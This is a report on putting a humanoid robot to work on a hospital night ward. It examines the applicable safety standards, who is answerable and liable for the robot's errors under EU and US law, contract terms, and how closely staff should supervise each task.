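The hospital then needs the test report, because a certificate often gives only the robot's model name. The report should state the software version, speed limit, load and arm position used in the test. A robot that stayed upright with empty hands may fall while holding a stack of sheets at arm's length. If the testers ran a fixed sequence of movements, they learned little about which movements the vision-language-action model would generate.

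Some sellers may claim to follow a standard that has not been published yet. ISO's drafts carry a notice that they may change and may not be called International Standards until they are published. The hospital should treat "designed to the draft" as a statement of intent.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

Older safety standards did not cover most humanoids. According to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. Prather, a director of the standards body ASTM International, said in the talk *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that stability was the main safety concern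 with humanoids and that no existing standard fully dealt with it.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which describes both the night-ward robot and the two-wheeled Alter-Ego. However, it applies only in industrial environments, which ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. This definition excludes a ward full of patients and visitors, though it might include a basement linen store. In that case, the robot would leave the standard's scope when it stepped out of the lift on task A.

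The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid even in a factory. It does not cover hazards from specific hygiene requirements or from strong magnetic fields, such as those around an MRI scanner.

In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft and still needed a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028 if there are no delays. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is to follow separately.

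### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the closest match for tasks A and B. Its revision covers service robots in both personal and professional use, which describes a linen robot that hospital staff send on errands better than "personal care" does. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft entered the approval stage on 24 July 2025. The 2014 edition remains in force until ISO publishes the revision, which was still unpublished in June 2026, so the hospital should check its status again before signing a contract.

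The 2024 draft addresses hazards individually, including collisions, instability while carrying loads, and autonomous decisions. For most of them, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add safeguards, then warn the user about what remains, and then verify the result. The manufacturer must also decide how reliable each safety function has to be, based on how severe an injury could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A frail patient in a corridor could be severely injured and may be unable to avoid the robot, so a function that slows the robot near people would need a high reliability rating.

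For these ratings, the draft draws on an older standard for control systems, ISO 13849, which grades safety functions from a to e. At level d, the second highest, dangerous failures must average less than one per million hours of operation, or about 274 years for a robot working ten hours every night. This figure covers faults in the control system, not cases where a scanner works as designed but misses a foot under a trailing blanket.

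The data used to design the safeguards may not suit patients either. The draft relies on other standards for ergonomic design and for how fast people's limbs approach a machine. A footnote requires manufacturers to consider whether such data apply to the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A hospital could reasonably ask the manufacturer how it did this.

Both the draft and the final draft exclude robots as medical devices. This could mislead a buyer, because the 2024 text also applies to robots with several intended uses if just one of them is in scope. A manufacturer could therefore certify the night-ward robot based on tasks A and B and sell it for all three tasks. The certificate would be genuine but would not be evidence that the robot can safely steady a patient.

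Cleaning is another weak point, because the draft's table of contents lists disinfection only under wearable robots. The standard's requirements apply to the manufacturer and supplier, so they don't cover how the hospital should run the robot. A new American standard, R15.08-3, sets out duties for users of mobile robots, but Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes it as covering daily manufacturing operations. A hospital could still borrow from it when writing its own procedures.

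ISO is also working on a common safety standard for industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. The current version excludes medical devices, the lifting or transport of people, and hygiene-related hazards, so it would not fill the main gaps for a hospital.

### Medical electrical equipment

For task C, the hospital should look for the IEC 60601 family of standards. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an overview of the draft revision, lists these as the standards for medical robots. The general standard, IEC 60601-1, covers hazards such as electric shock and moving parts. It also requires the manufacturer to identify the device's "essential performance", meaning any function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a robot steadying a patient, that surely includes holding the load until the patient is safely seated. Industrial robots commonly respond to a fault by cutting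 motor power, but doing so here could itself break that requirement.

One of the family's more specific parts, IEC 80601-2-78 from 2019, covers robots that physically interact with patients to help with impaired movement, for example in rehabilitation. It is the best existing match for task C. But unlike a therapy machine with a fixed base, a free-standing robot on two legs can fall together with the patient. The standard for actively balancing robots excludes medical use, so the seller should show how the manufacturer dealt with this hazard, and a certificate for the general standard alone would not be enough.

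Tasks A and B do not make the robot medical equipment, so the IEC 60601 family does not apply to them. If a seller cites IEC 60601 for a linen robot, the hospital should ask what the laboratory tested, because it may have been only the charger.

### China's first six humanoid standards

In October 2026, China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The standards have no special status under EU or US law, but hospitals outside China are likely to see them in sales material because Chinese companies make many of the available humanoids. Unitree, which makes the G1, helped draft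 the perception standard.

The whole batch is voluntary, as RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), a Chinese trade site's report, notes. A "requirement" in these standards therefore binds only a company that claims to meet them. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an article in the Beijing Daily, gives these figures:

| What the standards measure | Figure | Status as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed near people | 0.5 m/s | Recommendation |
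| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success | Requirement |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% success | Requirement |
| Moving heavy loads | 15 kg or more | Recommendation |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy | Requirement |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | At least 1 m/s | Requirement |
| Updating data on the robot's own posture | At least 200 times a second | Requirement |
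| Calculating whole-body movement | Every 20 milliseconds or faster | Requirement |
| Controlling each joint | Every millisecond or faster | Recommendation |

The label for the grasping rates is less certain than the others. The newspaper reproduces the Chinese word for "shall" with the 20-millisecond figure and the word for "should" with the joint and load figures, but it presents the grasping rates only as levels that a robot has to reach.

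The 0.5 m/s limit is a recommendation in a voluntary standard, so a manufacturer can exceed it and still conform, although the article calls it a safety "red line". A conforming robot must be able to walk at least twice that fast. A hospital that wants the limit should put it in the contract and have the manufacturer enforce it in the robot's settings.

The grasping rate is the most informative number for task B. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a night, and each takes three grasps: one to pick up the box, one to open the cabinet after putting the box down, and one to pick the box up again. If each grasp succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, all three would succeed in about 73% of deliveries (0.9³). The robot would fail at least one grasp in the other 27%, or nearly three deliveries a night, and only about 4% of nights would pass without a failed grasp.

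Many of these failures would be harmless, since the robot could simply try again. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut the failure rate per grasp from 10% to 1%, though a glossy box that slips once will probably slip again. It matters more whether the robot detects the failure. A nurse can deal with a robot that stops and reports a dropped box, but a box left half inside a cabinet that no longer locks is much worse. A success rate does not distinguish between these two failures or show whether the robot picked up the right medicine.

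E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre that led the drafting on motion control, told the newspaper that the figures are minimums. The drafters settled on them in discussions with manufacturers, start-ups and users. They are probably a fair guide to what companies can achieve, but not necessarily to what a patient can safely tolerate. Test methods are also unfinished. *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动*, in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that work has started on a national series. A hospital should ask for the robot's actual success rate, and for the objects and number of attempts used to measure it.

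On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on humanoid ethics and others on electrical and mechanical safety. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the ethics standard would require users to actively confirm intimate physical contact, which might apply to task C. It would also require a unique, tamper-proof code on each robot. So far, these are only proposals to write standards.

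The ministry wants at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Hospitals do not seem to be an early priority, since the workplaces 周 (2026) named in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* were electrical substations and appliance factories.

### Walking performance

The first international standard for legged robots also came out in 2026, as part of a series on the performance of service robots. According to 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, it measures how well a robot moves over stairs, slopes and obstacles. It also assesses whether the robot can complete a task, including its perception, interaction and decision-making.

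A hospital could use the results to compare how two robots handle a ramp or a raised threshold. A robot that walks well should stumble less often. But this is a performance standard, so a good score is not evidence that the robot will avoid landing on a patient when it falls.

### Where the research is thin

Standards committees need evidence, and researchers have studied some hazards more than others. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions, and the review found that work on standards lagged behind the technology.

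The number of papers on a hazard may not reflect how dangerous it is. Still, an intruder who takes control of a 60 kg robot can cause the collisions that most of these studies try to prevent. The hospital should therefore ask for an independent security test as well as collision data, particularly if the robot is certified to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482.

The table shows how far each standard covers the night-ward robot. None of them requires a check that the right medicine reaches the right cabinet, so the hospital will have to test that itself.

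| Standard | Task A: linen | Task B: medicines to a cabinet | Task C: steadying a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014, in force | Partly: written for personal care robots | Partly: same limit as task A | Not covered as a medical device |
| Revised ISO 13482, final draft in June 2026 | Covers movement near people | Covers movement near people | Not covered as a medical device |
| ISO 25785-1, committee draft in June 2026 | Not covered on the ward | Not covered on the ward | Not covered |
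| IEC 60601 family | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but a fall by a two-legged robot needs separate evidence |
| China's six standards, from April 2027 | Walking and grasping performance; recommended speed near people | Grasping performance; recommended speed near people | Not covered: no reported figure for supporting a person |
| Legged-robot standard, 2026 | Walking performance only | Walking performance only | Not covered: no reported test of supporting a person |

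## Deciding who answers for the robot's actions

If the night-ward robot leaves the wrong medicine in a cabinet, the manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse may each plausibly think someone else is responsible, and no safety certificate settles which of them is. The hospital has to decide who answers for what before the robot starts work, because after an injury each of them will have a reason to protect themselves.

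"Responsible" can mean several things. A person who is answerable has to explain what happened and correct it. A person or company that is liable has to pay for the harm. A clinician is also professionally responsible for duties that come with a licence to practise, such as checking a medicine before giving it, and can lose the licence for neglecting them. These responsibilities can fall on different people. If a software fault sent the box to the wrong cabinet, the manufacturer may be liable and the hospital's head of clinical engineering may be answerable for accepting that software, while the nurse has done nothing wrong.

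### Who controls what

At least seven parties have some control over the robot in task B:

- The manufacturer designs the robot, sets its limits and releases its software.
- The AI model supplier, if it is a separate company, trains the model that chooses the movements.
- The installer maps the building and tells the robot's software which cabinet is which.
- The remote operator can take over, but sees the ward only through the robot's cameras.
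- The hospital board decides whether to have the robot at all and how many staff work at night.
- The ward manager decides which tasks the robot does on the ward.
- The nurse on shift sends the robot on an errand and can stop it if she is close enough to see a problem.

Surgeons who operate through a robot already depend on other people to keep it working. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* (Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 operations on children in Naples and Salerno and found seven technical incidents (3.4%), none of which injured a child. In three, the robot's arms lagged behind the surgeon's joystick. In two, the cutting and coagulation pedals malfunctioned, and in the other two, someone accidentally disconnected a power cable and the system shut down. The paper attributes the cable incidents partly to the layout of the operating room, which is managed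 by the adult surgery department that hosts the robot. If an instrument had slipped when the power was cut, the surgeon would have been holding the controls but would have had little to do with the cause.

Esposito and colleagues conclude that the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer should share responsibility. That fairly describes how faults arise, but it is not much use as an instruction, because three parties who share a duty to check the cabinet map may each assume another has done it.

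### The responsibility gap

It usually seems fair to blame people for a harmful act only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions, and he called this a responsibility gap.

The night-ward robot seems to fit his argument. When its model picks the wrong box, nobody chose that movement, and neither the nurse who asked for the delivery nor the engineers who trained the model could have predicted it. Punishing the robot achieves nothing, so apparently nobody is to blame for the harm to the patient.

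The weak point in this argument is its account of what a person has to foresee. The manufacturer could predict that mistakes of this kind would happen at some rate, even though it could not predict this particular one. If its tests show that one grasp in ten fails, it knows that the robot will drop or miss boxes on the ward, and so does a hospital that has read the results. Whoever decided that this was good enough for medicines controlled that decision and could foresee its consequences.

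The EU has closed much of the compensation gap by not requiring fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) says in its recitals that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The injured patient does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

An insurer's payment does not explain what happened or stop it from happening again. The hospital can appoint people in advance to do both. Someone who agrees to approve software updates is answerable for those updates, even if they could not have foreseen a particular failure, much as a minister answers for a department.

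The argument still holds in part despite these replies. If everyone tested carefully and the robot still failed in a way nobody had seen before, it would be unfair to blame any of them, and the hospital should say so rather than look for someone to blame. Even the directive leaves a small gap, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. This defence looks hard to use for learned software, since engineers know that such models make surprising errors.

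### When the nearest nurse takes the blame

The opposite danger is that the hospital quickly blames the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

A nurse is easy to blame because her name is on the order, she was on the ward, and her regulator can discipline her but not a neural network. Anyone can also understand a failure to read a label, while an expert may need weeks to work out why the model chose the wrong box.

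An example with invented figures shows why this can be unfair. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a night and brings the wrong medicine once in 500 deliveries, or about seven times a year. If nurses catch 95% of these errors, they will still miss one roughly every three years. The nurse who misses it will look careless, even though she and her colleagues caught 19 out of 20. The hospital could have predicted when it adopted the process that somebody would eventually miss one.

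There is a good argument for leaving some responsibility with bedside staff, because a final human check prevents a lot of harm and people check less carefully if they aren't held responsible for the result. Esposito and colleagues say that doctors cannot legally delegate their professional liability to an automated system, and that surgeons must understand the robot's limits and be able to switch to conventional surgery when it fails.

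A surgeon who controls a robot from a console directs every movement and has one patient, whereas a nurse on a night shift may be two rooms away from the robot, caring for someone else. The nurse should be responsible only for robot actions that she can see, has time to check and can stop. She can be expected to read the label on a medicine the robot brings before giving it to a patient, but not to supervise the robot as it picks the box from a shelf in the basement.

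### What nurses and caregivers expect

Some nurses already expect to take the blame if following AI advice harms a patient. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups held over Zoom between April and June 2026 with 38 intensive care nurses from two hospitals in Istanbul. The groups discussed five invented scenarios, including robotic care and a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. One nurse said that if staff followed AI advice without questioning it and the patient came to harm, "then the fault is ours. We cannot blame AI."

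These nurses wanted authority to match that responsibility. They would accept AI recommendations if they could question, delay or override them, and they welcomed robots for transport and heavy work. One nurse did not want a robot to give medicines, another would not let one into a patient's room without a nurse, and a third would not trust AI with children. Under a rule against entering patients' rooms alone, a nurse would have to go with a robot like the Charité's when it checked supplies there.

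For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses on four general medical wards in Singapore between October 2023 and June 2024. The hospital had run small pilots and demonstrations but did not use robots routinely. The nurses hoped that robots would lift, turn and transport patients and fetch simple items like water, but they worried about malfunctions and relying on robots too much. One said that "we as humans should know how to override it and take over", and another wondered whether a robot would help or just add to the workload.

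They asked for hands-on training during working hours, gradual introduction and fast technical help. Tan and colleagues argue that trust depends on more than staff attitudes, and that a hospital has to earn it with clear task limits, rules for calling for help, procedures for when the robot is out of service, and someone in charge of maintenance.

The largest of the three studies, *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), compared countries and types of robot. It surveyed 298 people online who had professional experience or affiliation in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four types of robot, rated each on seven-point scales and could answer open questions. Their average overall ratings were as follows:

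| Robot in the video | United States | Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.84 | 6.21 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.46 | 6.10 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.73 | 6.09 |
| Assists with walking (exoskeleton) | 6.07 | 6.59 |

The type of robot explained at most 1.6% of the variation in scores on the measures the researchers tested, such as expected usefulness and ethical judgement. Differences between countries were larger on some questions. Participants in the United States were more willing to use a delivery robot in the near future (4.85, against 3.67 in Mexico and Chile), possibly because those in Mexico and Chile worried more about cost and access.

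The written answers are more useful for task B. One participant imagined the robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Another imagined it malfunctioning while moving a patient and said the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer might be to blame. Participants in the United States raised accountability more often than those in Mexico and Chile.

Studies of imagined robots can show what staff fear, what conditions they would set and whom they expect to take the blame, but not how many wrong boxes a nurse would catch or whether hospitals and courts would blame her. About 92% of the Istanbul nurses had rarely or never used AI for clinical problems, the Singapore nurses were all women aged 21 to 32, and Londoño and colleagues' participants judged robots from short videos.

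A nurse who believes she would be at fault for the robot's actions may be wrong about the law. Her belief may still affect safety, because someone who expects blame has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. A hospital could interview its staff about this before the robot arrives and again after a few months of real deliveries.

### Product liability in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The new rules normally cover a robot only if a company first supplied that individual robot in the EU on or after that date, so the old rules still cover one supplied in November 2026. EU countries must write the directive into national law, and patients generally cannot rely on a directive alone against a private company. On 4 December,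 Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Under the directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, its cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after it is sold.

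Software counts as a product, including AI and cloud-based software. The supplier of a defective AI model can therefore be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many humanoid makers are, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the robot was safe when sold if its own update later caused the defect.

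Patients rarely have the evidence to prove a defect in a robot, so the directive helps them in two steps:

- A patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can still try to prove otherwise.

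The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the recitals, a product fails to meet these rules if it cannot log its operation where the law requires it to. In technically complex cases, the patient may only have to show that a defect was likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example.

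Some of these rules protect nurses indirectly. Warnings alone do not make a defective robot safe, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a manual that tells nurses to watch the robot at all times. Foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, such as those a nurse might make at the end of a night shift. If both a defect and a nurse's mistake contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from the hospital.

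The disclosure rule has two gaps that could matter a great deal in a claim over the robot. It covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over. It also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the patient sues the manufacturer but the hospital holds the event log, the directive does not give the patient access to it.

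### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers claims against companies that make or supply the robot. A patient who wants to claim against the hospital for carelessness, such as having too few staff to supervise the robot, has to use national law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have made some of these claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions.

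The Commission said in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among EU countries, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October 2025. The law that applies when a patient sues a hospital therefore depends on where the patient lives. German law, for example, presumes that the treatment provider made a mistake if the patient was injured by a risk the provider could fully control.

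Politicians are still arguing about the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI the same way. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

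Neither argument fits a hospital humanoid very well. The new Product Liability Directive already treats the maker of a defective robot much as it treats the maker of a defective charger. The AI Act sets safety duties but does not compensate patients, and its duties for deployers do not apply to a robot that counts as machinery. Patients still lack help when their claim is against the hospital, which chose the robot, the ward and the staffing.

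### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the US, negligence law is mainly state law, so details vary. A patient who sues a hospital for negligence has to prove that the hospital owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonably careful hospital would, and that this caused the injury. The claim can concern the hospital's own decisions, such as putting a poorly tested robot on a ward or giving a nurse so many patients that the nurse can't supervise the robot.

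An employer is also liable for the negligence of employees in the course of their work, so the hospital normally pays if a nurse is careless. The hospital is generally not liable in this way for independent contractors, though there are exceptions. If an outside company employs the remote operator, a patient may have to sue that company as well.

Product liability covers the robot's manufacturer and sellers. A patient can argue that the robot was not built as designed, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. Courts in most states treat hospitals as providing a service rather than selling products, so strict product liability seldom applies to them.

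In many states, a patient who claims a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. The patient would find it hard to show that training a learned model differently would have prevented the error, and much easier to show that the manufacturer could have added a barcode scanner that rejects the wrong box.

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena them from third parties. If a party loses electronic records, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them. This rule is more lenient towards defendants than the EU's presumption of a defect, which does not depend on intent.

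### The wrong medicine in the cabinet

Suppose a nurse asks the robot at two in the morning to bring a box of blood-pressure tablets from the pharmacy to cabinet 4, but the box that arrives contains a blood thinner. At the morning round, another nurse takes tablets from it and gives them to a patient, who later bleeds. This could have had several causes, and who is liable depends on which it was.

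| What went wrong | Likely liable in the EU | Likely liable in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The model gripped the neighbouring box | Manufacturer, and the model supplier if its model was defective | Manufacturer, if the patient proves a defect |
| An update made the robot misread labels | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| The installer swapped two cabinets on the robot's map | Installer, under national law, and possibly the manufacturer if it authorised the work | Installer, for negligence |
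| The remote operator took over and chose the wrong box | Operator's employer, under national law | Operator's employer |
| The pharmacy packed the wrong tablets | Hospital | Hospital |

In any of these cases, the hospital may also be liable for its own negligence if it did not require a barcode scan at the cabinet and a careful hospital would have. Product law could also apply in the case of the remote operator. The directive does not cover human services as such, but the software may be defective if the operator chose the wrong box because it showed an old camera image.

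The nurse at the morning round had a professional duty to read the label and match the medicine to the prescription. If she skipped that check, she has to answer for it, and the hospital, as her employer, will normally pay for her share of the harm. In the EU, her mistake does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the patient. In the US, the manufacturer could argue that the nurse was the real cause, and in some states it would then pay only its own share.

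The nurse who ordered the delivery did nothing wrong, since she asked for the right medicine and could not see which box the robot picked. To show that, she needs a record of her instruction, who or what controlled the robot when it gripped the box, and the robot's software version.

### One named role for each decision

The hospital can prevent many disputes over responsibility by writing down in advance who answers for each decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report about companies that make general-purpose AI models, offers a possible pattern. The code separates overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. It also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information. A ward manager put in charge of the robot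 cannot meaningfully answer for it without access to its error reports.

The table for task B could look like this. Each role needs a named person and a deputy, and the names should change with the shift where necessary.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the robot and its remaining risks | Board member for patient safety | Refuse or end the project |
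| Release a software version | Manufacturer's head of product safety | Withdraw the version |
| Supply the AI model | Model supplier's release manager | Correct or recall the model |
| Map the cabinets and routes | Installer's project engineer | Test every cabinet before handover |
| Accept an update on the ward | Head of clinical engineering | Reject it or restore the old version |
| Allow the robot to deliver medicines on this ward | Ward manager | Suspend deliveries at once |
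| Pack and label the box | Duty pharmacist | Hold back a doubtful order |
| Send the robot on a delivery | Nurse on shift | Cancel the delivery |
| Move the robot by teleoperation | Remote operator on duty | Stop, and refuse to take over if the view is poor |
| Give the medicine to the patient | Nurse giving it | Check the label and refuse the medicine |
| Check that these arrangements work | Head of internal audit | See all records and report to the board |

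In the table, nurses are answerable only for decisions they make themselves. No row lists the nurse on shift as answerable for "supervising the robot", because that phrase could cover almost anything that went wrong.

A court will decide who is liable by applying the law, whatever the hospital has written in the table. An outside company is bound only by what it has agreed to, so the hospital has to put the rows for the manufacturer, model supplier and installer into contracts.

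### What the contract should include

The contract should give the hospital its own copy of the robot's records in a form it can read without the manufacturer's help. It should set a deadline for handing over any records that stay with the manufacturer, perhaps 24 hours after a serious incident, and forbid deletion while a claim is possible. Under the new directive, a patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, within an overall limit of ten years, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Keeping everything that long would be expensive and bad for patients' privacy, so the parties could agree to keep records of routine nights for a shorter period and records of any incident for longer.

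The manufacturer should also tell the hospital about every software update, and what it changes, early enough for clinical engineering to test it. Urgent security fixes may need shorter notice. The hospital should be able to postpone an ordinary update without losing support, but if it refuses an update that corrects a known danger, it will find it hard to defend that decision after an accident.

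An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for certain claims. The hospital needs one because the directive compensates injured people but does not cover the hospital's own losses, such as a broken cabinet or a closed ward. The directive also allows only liable companies in the supply chain to recover costs from each other, so a hospital that has paid a patient for its own negligence may have to rely on national law or the contract to recover any of the money. The contract cannot limit a manufacturer's product liability towards the patient, but the parties can use it to divide the cost between themselves.

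The hospital's lawyers should look closely at the exceptions to the indemnity. If it lapses whenever staff "fail to supervise" the robot, it may be worth very little. The hospital should also ask for proof of insurance, since a bankrupt start-up may be unable to pay. If the hospital is borrowing a prototype, the manufacturer should accept liability in writing, because it might otherwise argue that it never placed the robot on the market or put it into service.

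Support hours have to match the robot's working hours. A night ward can't use a telephone line that closes at six in the evening. The contract should state how quickly an engineer will respond at night, and the robot should stay parked if no engineer is available.

Finally, the contract should specify who employs the remote operator, who gives the operator instructions and whose insurance covers mistakes. In the worked example, the operator sits elsewhere in the building and could be a hospital employee. If so, the hospital will usually be liable for the operator's negligence. If the manufacturer supplies the operator, the hospital should also know where that person works, what training they have had and how many robots they watch at once, because an operator watching ten may not notice in time that one has picked up the wrong box.

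## Deciding how closely people must supervise each task

The hospital's supervision arrangements determine whether a nurse can see, check and stop what the robot does at night. An arrangement that works when the robot is handling linen may be useless when a patient is halfway out of a chair.

### Five arrangements

From the closest supervision to the loosest, the hospital can choose between these:

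1. A person drives the robot by teleoperation.
2. A person approves each action. The robot proposes a step, such as gripping a particular box, and waits until someone accepts it.
3. A person watches and can interrupt. The robot goes ahead unless the watcher stops it.
4. A person comes when the robot sends an alert, and nobody watches in between.
5. A person reviews the records afterwards, too late to prevent harm but perhaps in time to correct the cause.

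Requiring a person to approve a robot's actions protects better against distraction than having someone watch and object. If the nurse is distracted, a robot that must wait for her approval only delivers late, whereas one that proceeds unless she objects will carry out any mistake she misses. Alerts are also limited, because the robot can send them only for faults it detects.

One delivery can combine several kinds of supervision. For example, a nurse might approve the errand, the robot might send an alert after two failed grasps, an operator might drive it out of the lift, and a pharmacist might review the night's deliveries in the morning.

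### Choosing by what could go wrong

How closely people supervise a task should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether staff could undo it, and how much time they would have to step in. The hospital should consider these factors for each thing that can go wrong, because a single task can involve very different dangers.

It is easy to overestimate how much time a supervisor has to intervene. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second reaches a patient one metre ahead in two seconds. A nurse 20 metres away, walking at 1.2 metres a second, needs about 17 seconds to get there. A remote operator could press stop sooner, but only if they were already watching that robot. Supervision can't realistically prevent this collision, so the hospital has to rely on automatic limits and use people for problems that develop more slowly.

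| What goes wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time to step in | Suitable supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: robot drops sheets | Yes | Hours | Review afterwards |
| A: robot gets stuck in a doorway | Usually | Minutes | Alert to a person who can move it |
| A: robot walks into a patient | No | About 2 seconds | Automatic limits |
| B: wrong box in the cabinet | Yes, until a patient takes the medicine | Until the next medicine round | A person approves the box after scanning it |
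| B: cabinet fails to lock | Yes, until someone takes something | Minutes | Alert, and a nurse checks the lock |
| C: arm goes limp or locks rigid | No | About 1 second | A staff member beside the patient with hands free |

In task C, stopping the arm may make the patient fall, so the supervisor has to be close enough to hold the patient. The robot might still reduce the strain on the nurse's back, but she would still have to stay with the patient, so a ward with one nurse should not count the robot as an extra member of staff.

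Supervising every task as closely as possible can create risks of its own. An operator who drives the robot sees the ward only through its cameras and acts after a delay, and a nurse who has to approve every grasp will soon stop looking at what she approves.

### What the AI Act means by oversight

Two articles of the AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems, and a hospital that neither article binds can still use them as a checklist. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web page with the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out what the manufacturer must make possible. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

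- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- step in, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use could be dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Before using the system at work, it must tell the affected staff and their representatives. The Future of Life Institute's text shows that the July 2026 amendment changed neither article.

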